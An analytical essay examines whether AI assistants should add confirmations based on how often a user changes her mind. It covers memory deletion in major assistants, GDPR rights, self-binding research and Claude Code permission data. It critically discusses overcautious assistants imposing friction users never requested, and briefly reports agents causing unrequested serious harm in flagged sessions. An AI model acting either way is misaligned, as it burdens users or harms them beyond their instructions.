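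Akbulut and colleagues also didn't vary whether the chatbot announced that it was using its memory, and there seems to be no published experiment on how such an announcement affects trust. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) summarises older research on trust in automation, which holds that users need to be able to anticipate when a system will recall something and when it will ask for clarification. Maya can learn that her assistant asks before ending contracts, but she would find it much harder to anticipate prompts that depend on a running count of her reversals. An announcement might help her anticipate them, even if she disliked its content.

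### Reasons to welcome some deterrence

Some of the reversals that confirmations prevent are no loss. A restaurant that holds a table for Maya may turn other people away, so if she cancels half her bookings, it would be reasonable to want her to think before she makes one. She might want that herself. But she can avoid reversals either by giving better instructions or by putting up with the results of bad ones. Both improve her record, so an assistant that adds confirmations based on that record would reward both equally.

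A good question can also improve how people use an assistant. Most participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues preferred being able to check an agent's work along the way. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people made more accurate decisions when an assistant adapted to how much they currently trusted it. They were less likely to reject good advice when their trust was low, or to accept bad advice when it was high. This is evidence that treating users differently can help them. However, the assistant in the experiment could observe each person's trust after every interaction, and simple rules for inferring trust from past interactions did poorly. Counting reversals is a similarly simple rule, and an even less direct measure of what the assistant needs to know.

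Users might also resent an assistant that ignores an obvious pattern. If Maya's flights change every month and she rebooks her hotel each time, a human secretary who kept booking non-refundable rooms would seem obtuse. This is a strong argument for remembering her past changes but a weak one for adding confirmations. Maya needs the offer of a refundable room, which would make her next change cheaper.

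### What a direct experiment would look like

A direct test would need a way to know when a participant ought to change something. Researchers could have people plan a series of trips with an assistant over several days and pay them according to how well the final plans met a set of goals. They would have the assistant occasionally make a mistake, such as booking the wrong day. Participants would also sometimes get news that made an earlier choice worse, such as the closure of a museum. Those who noticed a problem but didn't mention it would earn less.

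An experiment could compare three groups of users. The first would get confirmations only before actions with serious consequences. The second would get extra confirmations at random, with no explanation. The third would get as many extra confirmations as the second, but the assistant would say it was asking because they had changed earlier instructions. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of mentioning users' past changes from the annoyance of being interrupted.

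The main measures would be the share of planted mistakes participants corrected and the share of outdated choices they changed. If the record only made people more careful, the third group would make fewer slips in their first instructions and correct the assistant as often as the second group did. If it deterred people from making changes, the third group would correct fewer of the planted mistakes. The researchers would have to ask participants afterwards which mistakes they had noticed, since someone who overlooked a mistake wasn't deterred from correcting it.

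Researchers should measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by behavior, such as how many optional tasks people hand over and how often they accept a plainly wrong suggestion. They should also count how often people start a fresh conversation or make a booking themselves, because a reversal that bypasses the assistant would otherwise look like a settled decision. With one planted mistake per person, they would need roughly 290 people in each of three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who correct it. The total of about 870 is slightly fewer than Akbulut and colleagues had.

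## Seeing, correcting and clearing the record

Maya would have less reason to put up with a dinner at the wrong time if she could see what the assistant has stored about her and remove what is unfair. But if she deletes the line "often changes her mind" from its memory settings, the assistant may still ask her extra questions, because that line may be only one of several things that lead it to do so. She could reasonably expect the deletion to stop them.

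### Four things to delete

Maya deleted a stored entry that was based on conversations in which she rebooked the hotel, moved the meeting, and cancelled and restored the newsletter. The inference that she is changeable can remain after any one written version of it is deleted. It could appear as "likes to keep her options open" in the notes on a holiday, or a model could infer it again from the old conversations without storing it. There may also be a learned setting that controls prompts, such as the estimates FABLE keeps for each user.

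| What Maya deletes | What can remain |
|---|---|
| The entry | The conversations, the same idea in other words, and the learned setting |
| The conversations | The entry and the learned setting |
| Every written version of the inference | The conversations, from which software can infer it again |
| The learned setting | The entry and the conversations, from which the system can learn it again |

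Deleting only part of the record can leave Maya worse off. Suppose she deletes the conversation about the hotel because it contains her travel plans. If the assistant keeps a separate count of her reversals, the count stays at three, but the evidence that her flight had changed is gone.

Correcting an event also has a slightly different effect from deleting it. If the assistant accepts that the meeting was its own mistake, Maya has two reversals in ten instructions, and her estimated chance of reversing the next one falls from 16.7% to 13.3%. If it deletes the instruction, she has two in nine, and the estimate is 13.8%. Clearing all ten instructions returns the estimate to 10%, the same as for a new user.

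### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini allow

The main consumer assistants all let users remove remembered information, but the same action has different results in each. The table is based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), except for two Gemini cells that are based on press reports. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* describes what happens when a user deletes an entry, and Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes what happens when she switches memory off.

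| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | A summary, and on some accounts a list of saved memories | A list of everything in memory, by topic | A summary, on eligible accounts |
| Deleting an entry | Leaves the chat | Leaves the chat | Leaves the chat |
| Deleting a chat | Can leave a saved memory made from it | Leaves memory entries made from it | Stops Gemini using that chat to personalise |
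| Switching memory off | Leaves the chats | Pausing keeps the entries, resetting deletes them | Keeps what Gemini has already learned |
| What the company may keep | Logs of deleted saved memories, for up to 30 days | Whatever its rules for keeping chats allow | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

Maya might never find the line in ChatGPT, because the summary can leave out details that are less relevant, that OpenAI considers unsuitable for a summary, or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. If she does find it, she can correct it or choose "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this option reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the source. That is enough for someone tired of hearing about her divorce, but it is less useful against extra confirmations, because an assistant could stop mentioning Maya's indecision and still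 act on it.

ChatGPT can also rebuild what she removes. If she turns memory off and later back on, it may create new memories from the chats still in her history. To fully remove a saved memory, she has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first shared the information, then check her archived chats, files and connected apps. If she has connected her mailbox, the newsletter's goodbye and welcome-back emails will still be in it.

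Claude's list is easier to check, since Anthropic describes it as a set of short files containing everything Claude remembers. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from the daily summary, but in the newer system the entries stay until the user deletes them individually. Maya, if used to the old system, could delete all three conversations and wrongly assume that the label had gone too.

Conversations held while Claude's memory is paused never enter it, and a reset empties it. But on paid plans Claude can also search past chats, a feature with its own switch. Unless Maya turns that off too, a search could bring back the newsletter story, and Anthropic's description doesn't rule out Claude saving a new note about it.

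Anthropic excludes some sensitive subjects from memory by default, including health, religion and politics. A tendency to change one's mind isn't on the list, although many people wouldn't want an employer to read about it. On company accounts, the owner can't view or edit a member's individual memories, but administrators can export them along with the chats.

Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. A user can stop Gemini personalising its answers from a particular chat by deleting that chat. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, people with work or school accounts can't delete their chats because an administrator controls their activity. The chats that Google keeps for human review are no longer connected to the user's account, so they are a privacy concern but shouldn't affect how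 Gemini treats Maya.

Availability varies most for Gemini. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that Google began offering personalisation from past chats to free users worldwide in February. The memory summary came later and is officially limited to adults in the United States with a paid plan, according to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026), though Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account elsewhere. A free user in Britain may therefore have an assistant that draws on her old chats but no official access to the summary. She can ask Gemini whether an answer used past chats, as 9to5Google suggests, but she would be relying on the model's own account of what it did.

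ChatGPT's controls also vary by plan, region and platform. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, including those on the free plan. On company plans, it is off until the owner allows it.

Users can now transfer memories between assistants, which creates another copy to delete. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes a prompt that people can paste into their current assistant to get a summary of their preferences, which they then paste into Gemini. If Maya's summary includes "often changes her mind", Gemini receives that label, possibly without the conversations that would explain it, because importing a full chat history is a separate step.

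None of the three companies describes a way for a user to see that memory changed a confirmation. ChatGPT may list sources under an answer, and Claude links to the old chats it refers to, but both features apply to what the assistant says rather than to when it asks for confirmation. A prompt before a cancellation could look the same whether everyone gets it or only Maya does. So even if she read every memory the assistant had saved about her, she couldn't tell which, if any, had led to the extra question.

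### Corrections that leave a trace

Gemini keeps a dated history of the changes a user makes to her memory summary, according to Engadget. Maya could use it to check whether a line she deleted has come back, or to find out when the line first appeared. But the history would also show when she removed a statement about often changing her mind. Google doesn't appear to have said whether Gemini uses this history when it answers, and there is no evidence that it does.

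A badly designed assistant could count Maya's deletion as a fourth reversal, which would raise her estimate to 19.4%. That would be a mistake, because she never told the assistant to remember that she was indecisive. She was correcting something the software had written. If she had asked it to remember that she likes aisle seats and then deleted that, she would have reversed her own instruction. The assistant might be unable to distinguish the two cases if its history records only edits and dates.

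Some ChatGPT accounts have a version history for saved memories. Anthropic's audit logs for company accounts record when an owner turns memory on or off, but not individual members' edits. The omission protects members' privacy, but it also prevents them from using the log to prove that they corrected an entry. A reasonable compromise is to make the history available to the user but not to the system that sets confirmations.

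### Erasing a fact and everything derived from it

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Olga Ohrimenko tried to make three current assistants forget something in August 2026. It reports that after she asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, ChatGPT brought it up in its next reply. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it wouldn't retain it, then referred to it again because it was still in the chat history.

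The Gemini example best shows why deletion is hard. The user says she lives in Paris and asks about a river, swimming and museums. She then deletes the four messages that mention Paris, including two of Gemini's replies. The remaining messages include an answer about swimming in the Seine and a recommendation to visit the Louvre. When she asks for a job application paragraph naming her preferred city, Gemini names Paris. These single examples show that the failure happens, but not how often.

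Ohrimenko calls a reply tainted by a message if the model had that message in its context when it wrote the reply, or had another tainted reply there. Deleting a message *m* then means deleting the whole set

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ written with *m* in its context.

This definition is strict, because a reply may not use every message in its context. It also makes deletion hard for ordinary assistants. They usually give the model the most recent exchange each time, so every reply depends on the one before it, and removing one message would mean deleting the rest of the conversation as well.

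Her system, DeLLM, avoids this by limiting how many earlier messages the model receives. It stores every message in a database and, when the user asks something, gives the model at most five that are close enough in meaning to the question. It records in a graph which messages went into each reply. To delete a message, DeLLM uses the graph to find every reply that depended on it, then removes the message and those replies.

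One test used 100 invented people, each described in ten statements, such as where they lived or what pets they had. Each system was given the statements, then asked to remove one, then asked questions. The comparison system kept the whole conversation in its context and was instructed to remove things when asked. It still answered correctly about the deleted fact 96% of the time with one OpenAI model and 98.5% with another. With DeLLM, the figure was 2.5% for both models, close to the 1% and 1.7% they scored by guessing with no memory. Answers about the remaining facts were as good as before.

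A second test, with longer facts about fictitious authors, is harder to interpret because the models could guess about a third of the answers without any memory. DeLLM's score on the deleted facts fell to about the level of guessing, from 95% to 27.5% with one model and from 92.5% to 37.5% with the other.

The comparison system was a weak one, since asking a model to disregard information still in its context isn't really deletion. A fairer comparison is a method that deletes every message whose meaning is close enough to the user's request. In a smaller test with 20 of the invented people, this method left 9% of the deleted facts recoverable at one setting and cut accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. When it deleted enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate, accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. This test is better evidence for tracking what each reply depends on, although the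 sample is small and both models were among OpenAI's cheapest.

Giving the model less to read made its answers less accurate. On 100 longer conversations, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 84% for a model given the full conversation. With the second model, the 
figures were 69% and 76%. DeLLM also misses connections between the user's own messages. If a user says that she lives in Paris and later that she runs beside the Seine, DeLLM draws no arrow between the two statements because the assistant wrote neither.

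If Maya deleted the hotel conversation, DeLLM would find the label that software derived from it. Ohrimenko suggests that a system could then write a new summary from the remaining sources. But if Maya deletes the label, DeLLM removes only what was derived from it, and the original conversations remain and could lead the software to produce another label. Maya would need the system to trace the label back to its sources, so that the assistant could show her the three conversations and ask whether to delete them too, or at least not to draw that conclusion from them again.

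DeLLM doesn't cover learned settings either. The assistant can easily correct a simple count by subtracting one reversal and recalculating. To remove the effect of one reaction, a system such as FABLE would have to keep a record of the reactions and relearn from the others, or return to its starting values.

Ohrimenko also proposes that DeLLM could list the messages it is about to delete, with the reason for each, and get the user's approval first. This is a good use of a confirmation because the user may have forgotten what depends on a message, and the list gives her new information however often she has changed her mind.

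### Rights under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people rights over their data regardless of which controls a company provides. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, so Maya has broadly similar rights.

Maya can ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15, and this covers more than what she typed. The EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments about a person count. "Often changes her mind" is an assessment of Maya, and so is an estimate of 16.7% stored under her account. But if the model draws the inference from old chats each time, there may be no stored assessment to disclose. The company also has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex, which is too slow for someone who wants to know why the assistant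 has just questioned her.

Under Article 16, Maya can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Completion may be more useful to her, because she did reverse three instructions and the company could defend a word as vague as "often". She could still ask the company to add that her flight had changed and that the assistant had misread the day. *Nowak* supports her, because the Court said that accuracy depends on what the data is for. An exam candidate can't use the right to correct his wrong answers, since they accurately show what he knew. By the same reasoning, Maya's log may accurately list her instructions but still be incomplete as evidence of her character.

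Article 17 of the GDPR lets Maya have her data erased on certain grounds, including that the company no longer needs it, that the company never had a lawful reason to use it, or that she has withdrawn her consent and the company has no other legal basis. Article 21 lets her object to the use of her data, including for profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, for example by predicting their preferences, reliability or behaviour. A system that estimates how likely Maya is to reverse an instruction fits that definition well. If she objects for reasons specific to her situation, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

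Maya's strongest right is to object under Article 21, but it applies only when the company's legal basis is its legitimate interests or a task in the public interest. If the company relies on consent, she can withdraw it instead. If it relies on its contract with her, she can do neither. For Gemini, Google relies on consent for Memory, on its contract with the user for answering requests, and on legitimate interests for customising its services, such as using past conversations to give a more relevant answer. Maya could therefore withdraw consent to Memory and still have to object separately to other personalisation based on the same chats. Google's notice directs users to a request form for objections and corrections.

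These rights cover the learned setting, at least when the company stores it under Maya's name. They are much harder to apply to a model trained on many users' chats, because no single number in the model is specific to her. OpenAI may use personal accounts' chats and memories to improve its models unless the user switches that off.

### The right to an explanation

Even after reading her whole file, Maya might not understand why the assistant asked her twice. In its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she couldn't afford it. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result, but the agency argued that its method was a trade secret.

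The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the two sides' interests and decide how much she could see.

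An explanation of this kind would suit Maya well. Her dinner booking would take eight minutes on the phone to restore, so on the earlier figures the assistant should ask before cancelling it if the chance of a reversal is above about 12.3%. The company could tell her, "We asked because you reversed three of your last ten instructions. With one reversal, we would not have asked." She would see that the decision to ask depended on the hotel and the meeting, and she could dispute both.

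She probably has no right to that explanation, though. The right belongs to people subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. An extra question about dinner isn't significant in this sense, and it probably isn't a decision about her at all, since she still makes the choice. An agent that refused to end an expensive contract would come closer. A wider right could be argued for, because Article 15 requires an explanation "at least" in those cases, and a recital mentions the logic of any automatic processing. But recitals aren't binding, and the Court didn't extend the right that far. British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

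The company might not know the answer either if the extra question came from a remembered sentence rather than a written rule. It could find out by repeating Maya's request with and without the sentence in memory, but that would cost far more than the original prompt. The test would make sense in response to complaints or as a regular product check, but not every time the assistant asks a question.

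### Clearing the record just when it matters

The obvious objection to giving users this control is that it defeats the protection. Extra confirmations would help people who act in haste, but those people can also clear the record in haste. Someone about to do something she will regret has a strong motive to remove whatever would slow her down. The Gambling Commission had a similar worry about letting gamblers set their own restrictions.

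The objection has little force for ordinary errands, because the record gives users little protection. By the earlier figures, it saves Maya less than seven seconds per instruction. After she clears it, the assistant treats her as a new user with a 10% chance of reversing an instruction, and it still asks her to confirm before ending a gym membership, as it does with everyone.

It is stronger in the case of the user who told the assistant on Sunday not to order takeaways during the week. If she clears its memory on Wednesday night and orders a curry, she loses a protection she set up deliberately. But that protection came from her own instruction, which the assistant can store separately from any record of how often she changes her mind. Clearing the record would then leave the takeaway rule in place.

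Letting old instructions expire would reduce the need to clear the record. Suppose each past instruction loses half its weight every six months. If Maya gave no new instructions, her estimate would fall from 16.7% to 14% after six months and 12.2% after a year, just below the level at which the assistant asks about the dinner booking. The record would fade at a steady rate, regardless of her mood. But the assistant would also forget slow patterns. If someone joins a gym every January and leaves every March, a short memory would lose most of that evidence just before it became useful. Users would also keep getting extra prompts until the old events had faded, including prompts caused by the assistant's own mistakes.

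The assistant could instead tell the user when it uses the record, with a line such as "Asking because of your past changes" and a link to see or remove them. Maya could then correct a mistake when it affects her, without searching through settings. She would also know that she is getting a question her neighbour isn't. This notice has more drawbacks than expiry. The prompt takes longer to read, someone looking over her shoulder can see it, and being reminded of her reversals may discourage her from making legitimate ones. It also lets her clear the record at the very moment the objection is about. And a company that can't tell whether memory led to the question shouldn't claim that it did.

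Separate deletion would let Maya remove the label and keep the useful facts, such as which gym she belongs to. She could also reset the learned setting without losing her conversations. But it would make deletion more complicated. Users of the current products already have to know that deleting a chat may leave a memory and that deleting a memory leaves the chat. With a separate control for learned settings as well, some people would clear one layer and believe they had cleared them all.

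A single "clear my history of changes" button could deal with most of this if it opened a list of everything it would affect, with a checkbox each for the entry, the conversations and the setting. Since deletion may be permanent, it is reasonable to ask every user to confirm once. The assistant should then return to the base rate for Maya and not treat the empty record as a sign that she had something to hide.

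## Friction set by the action or chosen by the user

Even if Maya cleared her record, the assistant could protect her from an expensive mistake with her gym membership. It could ask every user to confirm before it ends a membership that costs money to restart, let every user undo a cancellation for a day, or follow a rule Maya had set herself, such as "make me wait a day before I cancel anything". The argument for friction based on past reversals requires that no less intrusive option works as well, so it fails if any of these does.

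### One cancellation handled four ways

Suppose that at six on a Monday evening, Maya asks the assistant to cancel her gym membership. As before, rejoining costs £40 and she has a 16.7% chance of reversing the instruction, compared with 10% for her neighbour.

An assistant that uses her record of reversals would most likely give her a second prompt, which would catch almost nothing so soon after the first. To use that record, the company has to store her past reversals for as long as it wants to count them.

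An assistant that bases confirmations on the action asks Maya and her neighbour to confirm once each, and mentions the fee. Net of the ten seconds it takes to answer, the prompt saves Maya an expected 262 seconds and her neighbour 153. The assistant needs to know what the gym charges, but nothing about either person's past.

Treating everyone alike gets smaller cases, such as the dinner booking, slightly wrong. If the company asks for confirmation only when the average user would benefit, Maya loses the few seconds that using her record could have saved. If it asks whenever someone like Maya would benefit, the neighbour loses at most four seconds, but he sees more prompts and may pay less attention to them.

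How hard an action is to undo can also depend on circumstances that software can check. Before Claude Code runs a command that could discard a programmer's uncommitted work, Anthropic's automated check examines the current state of the project. Whoever gives the command, it can be harmless when all work is committed but destroy a day's work when it isn't.

With an undo period, the assistant cancels the membership on Monday evening without asking a question, and tells Maya she can reverse it until six on Tuesday. For both Maya and her neighbour, the undo period does as well as the prompt if it catches about 16% of reversals. There seem to be no published figures on what share an assistant's undo period would catch. It would miss regrets that take more than a day to arrive, like the one about the newsletter, but it could catch some that a prompt can't. If a flatmate cancels the membership on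 Maya's unlocked phone, the flatmate will also approve the prompt, but an email about the undo period might reach Maya.

An undo period works best when the gym agrees to restore memberships for free for a day. Otherwise the assistant has to wait before submitting the form, which delays everyone's cancellation. If the gym charges its £30 on Tuesday morning, the assistant should submit the form before then. It should also delete its record of the pending instruction once the period ends. A company that logged every undo as a reversal would discourage people from using the button.

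If Maya has asked for a day's wait, the assistant holds her cancellation until Tuesday evening. The gym takes one payment a month, so a wait that starts on a random day has about a one in 30 chance of costing her £30, or £1 on average. Catching every reversal would save her an average of £6.67 in rejoining fees, so the wait breaks even if it catches about 15% of them. She could do better by adding an exception for payments that fall due during the wait. The word "anything" needs narrowing too, since she presumably doesn't want to wait a day to stop an agent that is deleting her photographs. The assistant should ask about this when she sets the rule.

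| What sets the friction | What happens at the gym | Who is protected | Who is burdened | What the company stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's record | Maya gets a second prompt | Hardly anyone | Maya and people with similar records | Past reversals |
| The cost of undoing | Everyone gets one prompt, with the fee | Anyone who made a slip or didn't know the fee | Everyone, for about ten seconds | Nothing about the user's past |
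| An undo period | The membership ends, but anyone can restore it for a day | Anyone who regrets it by Tuesday evening | Nobody, unless the assistant has to hold the form | The pending instruction, for a day |
| Maya's own rule | The assistant waits a day | Maya, if she regrets it by Tuesday evening | Maya | Her rule and the pending instruction |

For the gym, one prompt for everyone provides nearly all the benefit, and an undo period would be a good addition. The premise that no less intrusive option works as well is false in this case.

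### Binding oneself in advance

Maya's one-day wait is an example of self-binding, in which a user decides in advance to make a later choice harder for herself. The classic case is Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) describes people doing this to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, a tendency to plan one thing and then choose another when the moment comes. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. An assistant could help with any of these, for instance by refusing to order takeaways or by leaving restaurant offers out of a summary of the user's email.

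*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1982), distinguishes binding oneself from ordinary planning. A traveller who knows she will want to watch the late film normally makes sure that her hotel room has a television. A traveller who is binding herself asks for a room without one because she knows she will want to watch. Schelling says he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

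Maya's reversals look ordinary. When she booked the hotel, she would have wanted her later self to change the booking if her flight moved. A company that slows her down because she has often changed her mind is guessing that she wants to be restrained.

Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They at least have an order he gave in advance about what to do when he begs to be untied. Maya has given her assistant no such order about the gym, and her past reversals don't amount to one, however many there are.

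Elster came to doubt that political constitutions are a form of self-binding. The preface to his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A company that imposes a wait on users who often change their minds is likewise binding others, even if it describes the wait as helping them keep to their own plans.

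### When the user wants the restriction lifted

On Wednesday night, the user who banned weekday takeaways tells the assistant to drop the ban and order a curry. Under OpenAI's rule, her later instruction replaces the earlier one, so the assistant should order it. But if later instructions always replace earlier ones, nobody can use an assistant to bind herself. Schelling describes the same problem with promises. He asks whether we must, or even may, keep a promise to frustrate someone's later wishes after that person has released us from it.

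Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab in a film of *Moby Dick*, who begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith burn the stump of his leg with a hot iron. They hold him down, which saves his life, and he shows no sign of resenting it. Schelling at first thought this an easy case because, in Ahab's place, he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. He later doubted what those thanks would prove, since he would give them only when he no longer faced the iron. He has a similar worry about people who won't get up in the morning. He writes about them only when he is awake, so his account may leave out the view of the self that might prefer to stay in bed.

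According to Schelling, Elster suggested identifying the authentic self by its planning. One self typically plans ahead and arranges constraints while the other thinks only about the current episode, which could be a reason to side with the planner. On this test, we would side with the user's Sunday self. But people can plan carefully for bad ends. Schelling warns that "the wrong self gets the jump", and he doubts that we should always sympathise with abstinence, giving anorexia as an example. An assistant that enforced a ban on food deliveries could seriously harm a user with an eating disorder.

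Schelling argues that both selves can be authentic, so the problem is how to treat them fairly when they want opposite things. Looking for the real one won't solve it.

A delay on lifting the ban seems a reasonable compromise for an assistant. The user can end the ban whenever she likes, but the change takes effect the next morning. Schelling notes that the law uses mandatory delays in much the same way, to guard against an impetuous self that is in control long enough to act but not to outlast the wait. If the user lifts the ban on Wednesday and still thinks it is silly on Thursday, she can have her curry then. She misses one meal, but the decision she made on Sunday doesn't bind her for the rest of the week.

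The assistant should impose the delay only if she agreed to it on Sunday. If she only said "no takeaways on weekdays", the assistant has no authority to hold her to it and should order the curry on Wednesday. She also needs a way to skip the delay when circumstances change. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a forfeit if anyone sees him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. The user's reason may just be a broken cooker. The assistant can't check her excuse and should probably accept it, because if she is lying she loses at most the price of a curry.

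She can still phone the restaurant. An assistant's restrictions are weak, which is a good reason to allow them. Schelling thought that giving up freedom for the long term was least dangerous when it didn't depend on government enforcement, and an assistant can do little more than withhold its own help.

### Who accepts a commitment, and what it does

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested self-binding with a rural bank in the Philippines. They designed an account that locked a client's savings until a date or an amount the client had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its only attraction. Of 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28.4%) accepted. These clients could withdraw early only for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area, and none had done so after six months. Most of them also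 paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock but that was easy to break open, which suggests that some people value even a weak barrier.

After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group, a difference equal to about 81% of clients' initial bank savings. The estimate is very uncertain, significant only at the 10% level. Half of the new accounts never held more than the opening deposit. Another group of clients got a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. Clients offered the lock were 5.6 percentage points more likely than this group to have increased their savings, but the difference in average savings could easily be due to chance.

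The bank's clients were also asked to choose between money sooner and more money later. Some were impatient when choosing between now and next month, but patient when choosing between six and seven months away. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference for men was small. This is some evidence that people whose preferences conflict over time will ask for help, but those answers show such a conflict more directly than rebooking a hotel does.

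People can also choose commitments that hurt them. In John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), bank clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for defaulting on it. The average effect on savings was large, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. One possible explanation is that people who only partly understand their self-control problems choose penalties too weak to hold them to the plan. People who fully understand them are more cautious about committing and choose better terms when they do. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the study, 27% of clients took up the plan when offered it, and 42% took up an account that restricted withdrawals. A day's wait carries no penalty, so a user who finds it too weak loses very little.

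The most awkward evidence about letting users choose their own friction comes from a gym experiment with 1,248 participants. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that restricted their choices or penalised them for missing a target, with no financial reward for success. About half of those who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often. Both choices are unlikely to reflect a considered wish for self-control, and some people were probably just saying yes. The researchers found little association between accepting a contract and being time-inconsistent, and they estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall.

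A user might also put the friction in the wrong place. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $17. A ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute this to overconfidence. Members expected to go more often than they did, and they put off cancelling when their contracts renewed automatically. If Maya is like them, she is more likely to cancel too late than too early, so a day's wait before joining would protect her better than one before cancelling.

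### What users of coding agents choose

Programmers can set their own permission rules in Claude Code, and many use them to remove friction. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

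These could be informed choices. Writing a rule by hand takes some effort, and a programmer who runs the same harmless test 40 times a day has good reason to stop approving it each time. A single click on "don't ask again" also counts toward the 62%, so the figure is less dramatic than it looks.

Judging by their rules, many users seem to have allowed more than they intended. Only 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice, because a Python program can do almost anything. Some of these users will have known this, but others probably wanted to stop one kind of interruption and gave up nearly all of their protection by accident. Users' attention also falls over a long session, so fatigue probably caused many of the rules, although the figures can't show how many.

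A company could learn more by showing only the two or three prompts per session that matter most. If users still switched them off, that would be much better evidence of a real preference. The company could also ask users what they think their rules allow.

With Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic instead made friction depend on what the agent attempts, not on the user's past decisions. An automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It ignores the user's broadest permission rules, which apply again when the user leaves auto mode. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

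In sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence that checking the action works better than asking about everything. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

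Maya may never write a permission rule, but she could react to too many prompts in the same way. If the assistant keeps asking her to confirm dinner bookings, she may click "don't ask again" and lose the one prompt that would have shown her the £40 fee.

### People who will not ask for friction

The people who most need friction may never ask for it. The Gambling Commission had this concern about gamblers' voluntary limits, and evidence from gym contracts partly supports it, since the people who accepted the contracts weren't reliably the ones with a self-control problem.

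This is a good reason to have protections besides self-binding, but it does little to justify using a user's record of changing her mind. A user who never asks for extra confirmations still gets the prompt before ending a contract, and an undo period if there is one. She misses only the little time they would save her on acts that are easy to undo. If an act is too dangerous to leave to voluntary limits, a rule for everyone also covers people whose records are too short to show a pattern.

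Some users might welcome a wait but never think of asking. An assistant could mention the possibility to them.

### Offering the setting once

Suppose a user has left a gym and paid to rejoin it twice in two years. After finishing an unrelated task, the assistant could write, "You've paid to rejoin your gym twice. Would you like me to wait a day before I cancel memberships?" Her answer settles the matter. The assistant mentions specific events she can check and doesn't call her indecisive. Maya's three reversals wouldn't justify even this offer, because they have too little in common to suggest a useful setting.

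Anthropic made a similar one-time offer when it changed Claude Code's default. Users who had set a different default themselves might see a single prompt to switch, and nothing changed for those whose default was pinned. The offer was to remove friction, and the company plainly hoped people would accept, but it shows that software can present an offer once and leave people's settings alone.

Telling people that they often change their minds may make them less interested in a restriction. When Carrera and colleagues made gym users more aware of their time-inconsistency, demand for commitment contracts fell. A low acceptance rate wouldn't show that the assistant had worded the offer badly, because some people who would have accepted without the explanation may not have wanted the restriction.

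The assistant can make this offer only if it has kept some history. A company that would rather not keep any could show the setting to every new user, though many would see it before they had any reason to want it. If a user declines, the assistant has to remember that it asked, but it doesn't need to keep the reason.

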